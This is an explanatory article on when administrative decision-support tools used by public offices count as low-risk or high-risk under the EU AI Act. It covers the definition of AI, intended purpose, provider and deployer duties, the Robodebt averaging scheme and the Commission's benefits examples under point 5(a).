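# Administrative decision-support systems under the EU AI Act: when they are low-risk, and which voluntary safeguards are advisable

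## The AI Act's risk tiers and the tools that public offices use

An administrative decision-support system is software whose output informs a decision that an official formally takes. Municipalities, tax offices, benefit agencies and licensing authorities use such systems to sort incoming documents, search files, translate and summarise text, score applications or recommend an outcome. The main EU law on artificial intelligence in these tools is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024. Most of its obligations concern "high-risk" AI systems. Many of the tools in public offices fall outside that class, either because they do very little or because the legislature did not list what they do.

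The AI Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. Among other amendments to the Act, it postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

### From sorting mail to recommending an outcome

Suppose a café owner applies for a permit to put tables on the pavement. A tool can identify the type of document, route it to the right desk and copy names and dates into the register. The case handler (the official who examines an application and decides it or prepares the decision) may then use a search tool to find the applicable rules and earlier cases, a translation tool for a foreign certificate, and a language model to summarise a long file or flag a missing attachment. A scoring tool is closer to the decision. It estimates, for instance, the chance that the application contains false information, and the office uses the score to choose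 which files to examine more closely. A tool that recommends approval or refusal, perhaps with a draft letter, is closest to the decision, though the case handler still signs the result or sets it aside.

The official decides in each of these situations, but the consequences of an error differ. Misrouting a file delays the case by a few days, while a wrong recommendation becomes the decision if the case handler accepts it. The order of the situations is only a rough guide to how serious an error is. A summary that leaves out the applicant's explanation for a late filing can change the outcome as surely as a bad score, and a case handler who reads only the summary has no reason to suspect the omission.

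Some researchers have classified tools this way, by whether the software suggests, takes over part of, or replaces a human judgement. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) object that this groups very different systems together, since a "suggesting" system might produce a single number or several paragraphs of text. They instead sort systems into five types by technology. They separate types only where a technical difference changes what people can do with the system, such as whether a citizen can contest a decision or an auditor can inspect the logic behind it.

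- Hand-coded systems apply rules that people wrote. The American states of Florida, Texas and California have used them to determine eligibility for benefits, and the failures there typically came from wrongly coded rules. Legible rules can also discriminate. A rule that refuses benefits after six months without work may shut out women who took maternity leave.
- Glass-box systems learn their rules from data, but experts can still read what the system has learned. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a logistic regression trained on child welfare records scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of abuse or neglect. Auditors can look up which variables push a score upwards.
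- Black-box systems, such as deep neural networks, also learn from data, but even experts cannot meaningfully inspect the result. Auditors have to test the system's behaviour from outside. The example in the paper is a private one, a tool for screening job applicants that Amazon abandoned after it marked down applications mentioning women's colleges or sports.
- General-purpose systems are black-box systems that a developer, usually an outside company, has trained on broad tasks and that an office then adapts to its own. Large language models belong here. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot without enough testing on local law, and business owners received the false answer that employers may take a cut of their workers' tips.
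- Agentic systems are general-purpose systems that carry out sequences of steps and act on their surroundings. Estonia is rebuilding its government chatbot, Bürokratt, so that it can query public databases to answer a citizen's question.

The typology's categories do not match the AI Act's risk tiers, because the Act classifies systems mainly by use. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that a single tier can hold both a predictive policing model and a hospital triage assistant, although they differ in how explainable they are. A county that replaced its logistic regression with a neural network for the same scoring task would normally leave the tool's legal class unchanged, but its auditors could no longer read the coefficients. Technology affects the legal classification mainly at the bottom of the typology, where a hand-coded system may not count as AI.

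Keeping the five types apart also has a practical use, because a finding about officials who work with a risk score may not hold for officials who read machine-written summaries. In their review of 91 highly cited papers on AI in government, Rystrøm and colleagues found that 31% used one kind of system to motivate the research but studied another, and that 41% drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support.

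### Provider and deployer

The Act divides its duties mainly between providers and deployers. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and then, under its own name, markets it or puts it into service. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. When a city buys a document-sorting product, the vendor is the provider and the city is the deployer.

Public bodies can be providers too. A benefit agency whose data team builds a scoring tool and puts it into service for the agency's own use is both provider and deployer. If a ministry pays a contractor to develop a tool and then issues it to regional authorities under its own name, the ministry is the provider and the regional authorities are deployers.

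The provider of an AI system is responsible for classifying it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe this as a self-assessment supervised by market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check compliance with the Act. An office that builds its own tool is therefore the first to judge whether the strictest rules apply to it.

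A deployer can also become subject to the provider's obligations under Article 25(1) if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. An office with a general-purpose tool is most likely to trigger this rule by changing the tool's purpose. For example, if a social services department licenses a chatbot for drafting letters and then has case handlers use it to assess who qualifies for assistance, the department may take on a provider's obligations.

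### The Act's categories and the four-level pyramid

Most introductions to the Act show a pyramid of risk levels. The European Commission's *AI Act* page has four: unacceptable risk, high risk, limited risk, and minimal or no risk. The pyramid summarises the law, loosely in places. The articles themselves prohibit certain practices, set rules for high-risk systems and impose transparency duties for particular kinds of system. The minimal or no risk level covers the systems that remain.

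Article 5 prohibits nine practices by the European Commission's count, including harmful manipulation, the untargeted scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition at work or in schools. The prohibited practices closest to ordinary administration are social scoring and certain predictions that an individual will commit a crime. A typical decision-support system falls well outside these prohibitions, but an authority that rates citizens' general conduct should start its legal check with Article 5.

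An AI system can be classed as high-risk under Article 6 by either of two routes. The first, product safety, covers AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, and need a third-party assessment under the EU product laws in Annex I, such as software for robot-assisted surgery. This route rarely applies to public offices' casework. The second covers the specific uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas. The law firm Arthur Cox gives these as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and vocational training, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Under this route, a tool used in one of these areas can be high-risk only if its intended purpose matches a use that Annex III names, such as scoring exams or sorting CVs for recruitment.

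Transparency duties under Article 50 apply to systems such as chatbots and generators of synthetic content. These duties form the third level of the risk pyramid but are not really a separate tier, since a chatbot whose use makes it high-risk can also be subject to them.

The bottom level covers all remaining AI systems. Article 4 obliges providers and deployers of any AI system, including these, to support their staff's AI literacy. The European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) therefore goes slightly too far when it marks this level as "not regulated" in its pyramid.

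"Low-risk" is a convenient name for an AI system that is neither prohibited nor high-risk, but the Act does not define a tier by that name. The label describes the system's legal status and does not mean that any authority has found it harmless. A low-risk system may still be subject to transparency duties.

### What high-risk status requires

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) lists the main requirements for a high-risk system as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight and a conformity assessment. The provider must also meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, run a quality management system and monitor the system once it is in use. Deployers have their own duties under Article 26. According to the European Union's recitals to the AI Omnibus, these rules address risks such as bias, unpredictable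 behaviour and a lack of transparency. For most uses listed in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, and only biometric systems currently require an outside assessment body. The provider of a high-risk scoring tool must still do considerable work, including examining the training data, keeping logs and designing the tool so that a person can oversee it. If the tool is low-risk, the Act leaves nearly all of this to the provider's choice and to other laws.

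### Three ways to stay out of the high-risk class

A tool may fall outside the Act because it is not an AI system. Under Article 3(1) an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and the European Commission's draft guidelines note that not every automated decision-making system meets the definition. A program that multiplies a household's income by a rate fixed in law infers nothing. As a result, a hand-coded program that calculates the exact amount of a benefit may fall outside the Act entirely, while a language model that only edits the accompanying letter is covered. Researchers disagree on whether to call hand-coded systems AI, so an office cannot rely on whether a sales brochure or an academic paper uses the word.

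Other tools are AI systems, but Annex III does not list their use. Tools for assessing permit applications can fall into this group. Recital 9 of the AI Omnibus distinguishes high-risk systems from "other AI systems or models" and gives eligibility and risk-scoring tools for various public permits and licences as an example of the latter. It adds that bias in such tools can restrict rights or effectively keep certain groups from public services. A recital does not classify any particular tool, and some permits may involve a listed use. But the EU legislature evidently considered these tools and their possible harm, and did not add them to Annex III. Instead, it allowed their providers and deployers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a expressly states that this permission creates no obligation to look for bias.

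Finally, a tool may have a use that Annex III lists but be exempt under Article 6(3) because it only does one of four kinds of limited task, such as preparing a file for someone else's assessment. The provider must then document its reasoning before launch and register the system in an EU database. The European Union shortened the registration form in 2026 but kept both duties. A provider that concludes that its tool is not an AI system, or that Annex III does not list its use, has no comparable duty, so an outsider may find no record that anyone considered the question.

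### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were originally due on 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus postponed them because the technical standards that providers need were late, as were the national authorities. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission requested the standards from the European standards bodies in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. The amended timetable is as follows.

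| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025; the ban on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material, 2 December 2026 |
| Most other provisions, including transparency duties | 2 August 2026; providers of content generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| High-risk systems with a listed use (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
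| High-risk systems under product law (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the new rules start to apply comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The relevant date is that of the first unit of the same type and model, so a provider can keep supplying copies of an unchanged system. If the system is intended for public authorities, however, its providers and deployers must take the steps needed to comply by 2 August 2030, even if nothing has changed.

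For listed uses, the cut-off for older systems is 2 December 2027. If a benefit agency introduces a high-risk scoring tool in spring 2027 and leaves the design alone, the tool must meet the high-risk requirements from August 2030. If the agency significantly redesigns the tool in 2028, the provider must comply at that point. An entirely new tool introduced in January 2028 gets no grace period. The European Commission's draft guidelines still give the cut-off as 2 August 2026, which was the date before the amendment, but only the Regulation is binding.

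### The status of the draft guidelines

Article 6(5) of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on classification, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The guidelines were due on 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not release a draft until 19 May 2026. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, a report from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the delay as one of the main reasons the AI Omnibus moved through the legislature so quickly.

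The guidelines will not be binding even in their final form. The European Commission acknowledges in the draft that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. It also warns that a system's inclusion among the examples does not make its use lawful, since other legislation still applies. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, nevertheless expect the draft to influence how regulators assess individual systems. According to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, a provider whose classification contradicts the guidelines will need documented reasons for it. The same seems true of a public body, which may have to defend its classification before an authority that can compare it with the Commission's examples.

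The Commission first invited comments until 23 June 2026, then extended the consultation to 23 July, the date given on its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. In June, the law firm Slaughter and May wrote that there was no formal timeline for adoption, only a plan to finish before the high-risk rules take effect. Secure Privacy later reported, however, that the Commission had committed to adopting the final text by the end of 2026. No final version had appeared by early December, so the examples that providers now use to classify their tools may still change.

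## What classification depends on: the definition of AI and the intended purpose

Before a provider can compare its tool with the Commission's examples, it has to determine whether the tool is an AI system and what use it intends the tool for. How much harm the tool could do in a particular office does not directly affect either answer, and some of the results seem odd to applicants.

### The seven elements of the definition

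The definition in Article 3(1) has seven elements, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain each one. The Commission released a first version in February 2025, when the definition began to apply, and adopted the text that July. Like the later draft on classification, these guidelines are not binding, but the Commission still directed readers to them on its *AI Act* page in October 2026.

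| Element | The Commission's reading |
|---|---|
| Machine-based | The system runs on hardware and software. |
| Varying levels of autonomy | The system has some independence from human involvement. It is enough that a person enters the data and the system then produces an output that nobody specified exactly. |
| May exhibit adaptiveness after deployment | The system may go on learning while in use. The word "may" makes this optional. |
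| Explicit or implicit objectives | The developer encoded a goal, or one can deduce a goal from the system's behaviour. |
| Infers how to generate outputs | The system derives its outputs through machine learning or through logic- and knowledge-based techniques. |
| Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | These are four broad kinds of output, with differing degrees of human involvement. |
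| Can influence physical or virtual environments | The outputs affect their surroundings, which include digital spaces and data flows. |

Almost any program in a public office meets several of these elements, since it runs on a machine, serves some goal and changes something in a file or database. Inference separates AI from other software, and the Commission treats it as indispensable. Recital 12 of the Act excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The Commission reads the words "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to the phase in which developers build the system. An office's tool is therefore probably ordinary software if people wrote out every step of its method, but probably not if it derived the method from data.

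### A rule table, a spreadsheet, a regression and a language model

A city might set its permit fee for café tables on the pavement by zone and square metres. Officials entered every fee in a table and the program only looks up the right one, so it falls outside the definition of AI. Classification is less certain for a large set of rules. The Commission counts expert systems, such as early software for medical diagnosis, as AI because they draw conclusions from knowledge that specialists have encoded. A benefits program with several hundred interlocking rules resembles the fee table because people wrote all of it, but it resembles the diagnostic software because it chains those rules together to reach a conclusion about a person. The definition guidelines give no test for distinguishing the two, and a later passage even refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". An office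 with such a program would do well to record why it considers the program ordinary software.

A spreadsheet formula is easier to classify. The Commission lists standard spreadsheets without AI features under "basic data processing", together with database filters, and excludes them from the definition of AI. It also excludes dashboards that only display statistics, and some predictions. If an office tells applicants to expect a wait of six weeks because that was last year's average, the estimate is technically a prediction from data, but a basic statistical rule achieves the same performance, so the tool falls outside the definition. If a spreadsheet has a built-in language model, the office would have to assess that feature separately.

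Logistic regression is the contested case. It estimates the probability of an outcome, for instance that an application contains false information, with the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

Each x is a fact about the application, such as the number of earlier claims, and each b is a weight that determines how much a fact counts. A person chooses the facts, and the software estimates the weights from past cases whose outcome the office already knows. This matches the Commission's description of supervised learning elsewhere in the definition guidelines. One of the Commission's examples is fraud detection trained on labelled transactions.

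Yet paragraph 42 of the same guidelines excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that accelerate or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The European Commission reasons that these systems can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and it treats many years of established use as a sign of this. The exclusion could be read widely, to cover regression itself, or narrowly, to cover only software that helps a calculation run faster or more efficiently. The Commission's examples, which concern weather simulation and satellite bandwidth, support the narrow reading and have little in common with scoring people.

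The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a digital rights organisation, addressed this point in its response to the 2026 consultation on the draft classification guidelines. According to CADE's summary, *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, it opposes any exclusion of linear and logistic regression from Annex III, arguing that such systems can significantly affect fundamental rights when banks, insurers or welfare agencies use them.

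The narrow reading of the exclusion is the better one, though only the Court of Justice can settle the matter. Under the wide reading, two agencies could score the same applicants for the same purpose, one outside the Act with a regression and the other under the full high-risk rules with a small neural network. Annex III also lists credit scoring, where logistic regression is a standard method, and it seems unlikely that the legislature listed this use but meant to exempt much of the software used for it. The argument for the exclusion is that the legislature wanted to keep simpler traditional software outside the Act, and that the European Commission justifies the Act partly by the difficulty of finding out why an AI system reached a result. An auditor can read the weights of a small regression in an afternoon. But readable weights do not prevent the model from reproducing bias in past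 decisions, and the applicant normally never sees them. Until the Court rules, an office that scores people with a regression takes a real risk if it classifies the tool as not AI.

A language model clearly meets the definition of an AI system. It learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), which the European Commission gives as an example of self-supervised learning, and it produces content. A model that a vendor has frozen so that it no longer learns still qualifies, because adaptiveness is optional. Even an assistant that only corrects the grammar in outgoing letters is an AI system. Agentic systems qualify too. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that agents satisfy every element of the definition.

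### Robodebt: harm from an average

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how little the definition of AI has to do with harm. The Department of Human Services developed it to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits dating back to the 2010–11 financial year, and the government began a pilot in 2015. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford describes the method in The Conversation article *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. The scheme matched benefit records with past tax returns to find discrepancies. For many people, it then spread the year's income evenly over the year, compared this average with the income they had reported while on benefits, and treated the difference as the basis of a debt. The scheme also reduced human investigation of the discrepancies.

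In an invented example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, A$26,000 in all. She then loses her job, claims a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Averaging her earnings over all 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation attributes A$13,000 of undeclared income to the period when she earned nothing, and the agency asks her to repay benefits to which she was entitled. The arithmetic is correct, but the rule is wrong because her entitlement depended on what she earned in each fortnight.

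The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry that followed, made 57 recommendations. Its central finding on the method was that income averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with social security legislation. It also recorded that heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, but the government persisted until November 2019. In 2020 the government reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, and the prime minister apologised, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). The broadcaster SBS reports that hundreds of thousands of people were wrongly accused of owing money, and links the scheme to extreme debt, hunger and suicides. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new class action settlement that requires the government to pay a further A$475 million, according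 to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

EU law did not apply to the Australian scheme, but an identical calculation in a European benefit agency would probably fall outside the AI Act. People wrote the rule that the software carried out, and dividing a sum by 26 involves no learning, reasoning or modelling in the Commission's sense. The agency would then have no duties under the Act to manage risks, keep logs or design for human oversight, however many people received false debts. It would still have to comply with its benefits legislation, which the Australian department failed to do. A vendor's claim that its software "is not AI" therefore concerns which law applies, and an office cannot infer from it that the rule inside the software is right.

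### How the provider's materials fix the intended purpose

Once a tool counts as an AI system, its class under Annex III depends on its intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use for which the provider intends the system, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the provider's instructions for use, promotional or sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider must assess the system's class before placing it on the market or putting it into service.

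A system's intended purpose differs from its internal objective. The European Commission's guidelines on the definition of AI give the example of a company's virtual assistant, whose objective might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately and whose intended purpose might be to help a particular department with particular tasks. Two offices could run identical software with the same objective, one to answer staff questions about parking rules and the other to establish who qualifies for social assistance. The Act treats these two uses differently because their purposes differ.

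Sales material counts as much as the technical file in determining a system's intended purpose, so a provider has to keep its documents consistent. In its draft classification guidelines, the European Commission asks for a description that includes the system's functions and states its scope unambiguously. If a tool has several purposes, one use on the Act's high-risk list is enough to make it high-risk. A new brochure that advertises the tool for assessing benefit claims can therefore put its classification in doubt, even if the code hasn't changed.

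Splitting a tool into modules does not change its classification if their joint output materially influences the decision on an individual. The European Commission would treat the modules as a single system and classify it by its combined purpose. This could apply where one module extracts household data from an application, another compares the data with the conditions for a benefit and a third drafts a recommendation. The Commission applies the same principle to agents that work through linked actions. It leaves out functions that are genuinely separable and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

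### General-purpose assistants and the bare disclaimer

Many offices now buy assistants that can draft, translate, summarise and answer questions about almost anything, and vendors often describe them just as broadly. Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, if the provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose will include those uses and the system will be high-risk. This applies in particular where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

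A vendor cannot avoid a high-risk classification just by prohibiting high-risk uses in its terms of service. Suppose the terms prohibit all such uses, but a demonstration on the vendor's website shows the assistant reading an application for social assistance and suggesting a refusal. The Commission would regard the exclusion as insufficient because the demonstration promotes a use that the terms exclude. To be effective, a limit has to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the vendor's materials, from the contract to the sales presentation.

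For the vendor with the demonstration, this follows from Article 3(12), which names promotional material. It is harder to derive for a vendor that says nothing about high-risk uses. The Act ties the intended purpose to what the provider specifies and treats reasonably foreseeable misuse, which falls outside that purpose, as a separate concept. The Commission narrows the difference between the two by relying on foreseeability when the vendor is silent, and a vendor could challenge this in court. The Commission's concern is still understandable, because without such a rule a company could sell an assistant for all government tasks and avoid responsibility for the dangerous ones.

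A public buyer should therefore read the product pages as well as the contract, and ask the vendor for a concrete list of excluded uses. The position is less clear for an office that wants help only with letters but buys an assistant whose marketing covers listed uses. In a passage on credit scoring, the European Commission states that the compliance assessment should cover only a system's high-risk purpose. The Commission could usefully clarify in the final guidelines whether the same reasoning relieves a deployer that never uses the high-risk functions of the high-risk obligations.

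An office that builds its own assistant on a commercial language model, by contrast, writes the materials itself. Nannini and colleagues point out that the Act regulates the model and the system separately in this arrangement. The company that supplies the model has duties for it under a separate chapter of the Act, while the provider of the system built on it is responsible for the system. The vendor's compliance with the rules for models therefore does not determine how the office's assistant is classified. The office has to state what the assistant is for, and its guidance to staff would probably count as instructions for use. If a training slide shows case handlers how to have the assistant check a claimant's eligibility, a policy document that limits it to "administrative support" will count for little.

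### "The tool only advises"

Providers and offices often reason that a decision-support system must be low-risk because a person makes the final decision. The full argument is as follows.

1. The tool produces only advice, such as a score, a summary or a recommendation.
2. An official considers the advice, may depart from it and takes the decision.
3. A system is high-risk only if it takes the decision itself.
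4. The tool is therefore low-risk.

Premise 1 is often true, but it affects classification less than it seems to. The Act's definition of an AI system lists recommendations and predictions alongside decisions as outputs. The European Commission's guidelines on the definition give the example of recruitment software that proposes a candidate for humans to evaluate. The proposal is a recommendation, and it would become a decision if the employer applied it automatically. The software is an AI system in both cases, and recruitment is a listed use in both.

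Premise 2 is normally true as a matter of law, since the official signs the decision. But a signature alone is weak evidence that the official's review also corrects the tool's errors. Researchers have run experiments to test whether human review does this.

The argument fails at premise 3. In paragraph 70 of the draft classification guidelines, the European Commission states that the only relevant question under Article 6(2) is whether the intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III. Human involvement changes neither the purpose nor the area of use, so it has no effect at this step. The Commission adds that Article 14 itself requires human oversight for high-risk systems. The argument is therefore circular, because if an official's involvement were enough to take a system out of the high-risk class, a provider that complied with Article 14 would exempt itself from Article 14 and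 all the other requirements.

The mistake is understandable. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, it matters a great deal whether a decision rests solely on automated processing. An office that has worked with that rule for years may carry it over to the AI Act, which applies a different test.

Advisory tools can still be low-risk. One that recommends whether to grant permits for café tables may well be, if Annex III does not list that use. But its classification does not depend on an official's involvement. By the Commission's reasoning, the tool would stay in the same class under Annex III if the city let the software decide alone, though other laws might forbid that.

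The argument still has some force for tools with a listed use. In paragraph 71, the European Commission accepts that the type and degree of human involvement can help to show how limited a tool's task is, which matters for the Article 6(3) exemptions. For example, a benefit agency might use two tools, with an official deciding every case. One finds the legal provisions relevant to the type of benefit, and the official reads the file, establishes the facts and applies the law. The other evaluates the file and proposes a refusal, which the official checks. The amount of work the official does with the first tool is evidence that the tool's task is limited. The second tool makes the assessment itself, so its task is not just preparatory, even though the official can disagree with the result. A provider cannot obtain the exemption for a tool "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

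CDT Europe thinks the Commission has not applied its own principle consistently. CADE reports that the organisation objects to several examples in the draft, which it says wrongly suggest that human oversight can remove a system from the high-risk class. It also wants more emphasis on automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The objection concerns the examples, and paragraph 70 itself leans towards CDT Europe's position. If the final guidelines kept both unchanged, a provider could cite whichever supported the classification it wanted.

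### When an office changes the purpose

The provider sets the intended purpose at the start, but a deployer who later changes it can take on the provider's obligations under Article 25(1). The article expressly covers general-purpose systems and can apply even if the software is unchanged.

The social services department would change the purpose of its letter-drafting chatbot if the vendor's materials consistently excluded assessing claims, but the department told case handlers to paste in each application and ask whether the claimant meets the conditions for assistance. Assessing eligibility for essential public benefits is a listed use. Unless an exemption applied, the department would then have to meet the requirements for providers, even though it has never seen the chatbot's training data or design.

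The vendor may not have to help the department much. Article 25(2) generally requires the original provider to cooperate with the new provider and supply the necessary information, but not where the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A careful exclusion in the vendor's materials shows that the department changed the system's purpose, and it may also release the vendor from handing over the documentation.

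If the vendor had instead advertised the chatbot for assessing claims, the system would have been high-risk from the beginning. The vendor would have been the provider, and the department would have the lighter duties of a deployer. The vendor's wording can thus determine who bears the main burden, even if the case handlers use the chatbot in the same way. An office that keeps a dated copy of the product pages and terms at the time of purchase can at least show which situation it is in.

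Less formal changes are harder to classify. If one case handler pastes a claim into the chatbot against instructions, that is misuse, but it would hardly mean that the department has changed the system's purpose. If half the team does so every day and the managers know, the department can hardly rely on its written policy. The existing guidance does not say when such use becomes a change of purpose. According to CADE, CDT Europe has asked the Commission to specify when a deployer that changes a system's purpose takes over the provider's responsibilities. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that will address such cases. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), published by the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, discusses these alongside further guidelines on substantial modification and stresses that AI systems change frequently. Until the Commission publishes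 them, the safest course for an office is to treat each new instruction about what staff may ask an assistant to do as a possible change of purpose, and to check it against Annex III before issuing it.

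## Benefits and public services: where support becomes a high-risk use

An office that pays benefits or allocates care should first check point 5(a) of Annex III. It covers AI systems intended to help public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, "evaluate the eligibility of natural persons for essential public assistance benefits and services", or grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The services include healthcare.

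Each part of that sentence is a condition. According to the European Commission, the list in Annex III is exhaustive, and only a delegated act (secondary legislation that the Commission may adopt under the conditions of Article 7) can change it. A tool that does not meet every condition therefore falls outside point 5(a), however much it affects people's lives, though it may still fall under another entry.

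According to Recital 58, the legislature singled out benefits because people who apply for or receive them typically depend on them and are in a vulnerable position towards the authority. The Commission says a faulty system can hurt these people by wrongly finding them ineligible, selecting them for inspection, or putting them in a lower-priority group. Its concern with inspections and waiting lists, as well as refusals, explains much of its wide reading of point 5(a).

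### Who uses the tool, and on whom

The Act does not define "public authority". The European Commission takes its definition from *Fish Legal*, a judgment of the Court of Justice on access to environmental information. The definition covers administrative bodies at every level of the state, including those set up under public law that only the state can dissolve. It also covers private-law entities that perform services of public interest and have special powers that private parties normally lack. A municipality plainly qualifies, and so do the EU's own agencies.

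The words "on behalf of" extend the entry to private contractors. If a city hands its home-care applications to a company and the company buys a tool to assess them, the tool is high-risk, as it would be if the city used it. A charitable foundation that uses the same tool to distribute its own money is not acting for an authority, so point 5(a) does not apply to it.

The tool must also evaluate natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies or other legal entities. It meets this condition unless it is meant exclusively for assessing legal entities. The Commission counts sole traders and other self-employed people as natural persons even in their business activity. Its credit-scoring example makes this less clear, however. There, the Commission says that a system scoring the owner of an unincorporated business does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. This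 example is hard to apply to benefits. A freelance designer's accounts may determine whether she qualifies for income support, and a tool that reads only those accounts is still evaluating her. Until the Commission clarifies this, an office would do well to treat self-employed claimants as natural persons.

### Which benefits are essential

The Act does not define "essential" either. The European Commission, drawing on recital 58, refers to benefits and services that people need to participate fully in society or improve their standard of living. It sorts the main examples into three groups. Healthcare services include long-term care. Social security covers sickness, maternity, invalidity, old-age, unemployment and family benefits, as well as minimum income, housing benefits and help with access to water, energy or digital communications. Social services include social assistance, employment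 and training services, social housing and childcare.

Taken alone, the phrase about improving people's standard of living would cover almost anything of value that a public body gives away, including a culture voucher for every 18-year-old. But recital 58 also refers to dependence and vulnerability, and few 18-year-olds depend on such a voucher. The Commission does not say whether a benefit has to fit both descriptions. *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), a briefing on the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, treats the recital's broad language as an explanation of why the area deserves regulation, and notes that this language does not by itself make a system high-risk. On that view, the benefit has to fit the wording of point 5(a) itself, and a culture voucher is hard to call essential assistance. A provider could reasonably classify a tool for distributing such vouchers as outside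 point 5(a), but it should record its reasons.

The Commission applies point 5(b), on creditworthiness, when a public bank assesses whether a student or a first-time home buyer can repay a subsidised loan. If an office checks a person's creditworthiness to decide on a benefit, the Commission applies point 5(a) instead.

### Evaluating eligibility and acting on the result

The European Commission reads eligibility as covering both whether a person can receive a benefit and how much they can receive. A tool that only proposes the amount of a housing allowance, without assessing entitlement, therefore still evaluates eligibility. The evaluation usually comes before the decision, but it can also follow a provisional one. If an agency pays an allowance based on estimated income and checks the actual income at the end of the year, the check can show that the family must repay money or should receive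 more. An AI tool used for that check falls within the entry.

A tool that only evaluates eligibility for a benefit is high-risk, and so is one that only grants or withdraws benefits, even if officials or other software do the rest.

Point 5(a) lists granting, reducing, revoking and reclaiming benefits, but not denying them. The Commission includes denial anyway, under what it calls a "holistic approach", because recital 58 mentions it. This will rarely change whether a tool is covered, since a tool that proposes refusals will nearly always evaluate eligibility first, which point 5(a) also lists. Reclaiming matters more in practice. If a European agency used machine learning for the task of Australia's Robodebt scheme, recovering overpayments, the system would clearly fall within point 5(a).

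In paragraph 293, the Commission treats a system as high-risk even if it only approves benefits and leaves every doubtful case to an official. Its reason is that an approval may be wrong, and the authority may later take the money back. Someone who has spent a benefit in good faith for a year can be worse off repaying it than if the authority had promptly refused it.

### The examples compared

The European Commission also publishes its examples for point 5(a) on its AI Act service desk website. Seven of them show most clearly which uses are high-risk and which are not.

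| What the tool does | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Recommends to a case handler whether a person should receive unemployment benefit, for what period and in what amount | High-risk |
| Flags sickness benefit claims with possible errors or signs of fraud for investigation | High-risk |
| Checks applicants for social housing and ranks them by urgency | High-risk |
| Answers a case handler's legal questions about one person's application for care benefits | High-risk |
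| Indicates which body or official should assess an application | Outside point 5(a) |
| Matches people with suitable support services, using anonymised data, and pre-fills applications | Outside point 5(a) |
| Assesses companies' claims for reimbursement of costs | Outside point 5(a) |

The unemployment tool evaluates eligibility by comparing a person's circumstances with the conditions for the benefit, while the matching tool looks for services that suit the person's needs. The Commission's stated reason for leaving the matching tool out is that it does not evaluate eligibility, so a vendor cannot take an eligibility checker out of the high-risk category by anonymising its data. It is also unclear how software could pre-fill a person's application from anonymised data alone. The distinction between the tools is less clear in practice, because a useful matching tool won't suggest a disability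 allowance to someone who obviously fails the conditions. If it tests those conditions to decide what to suggest, it is hard to say that it does not evaluate eligibility.

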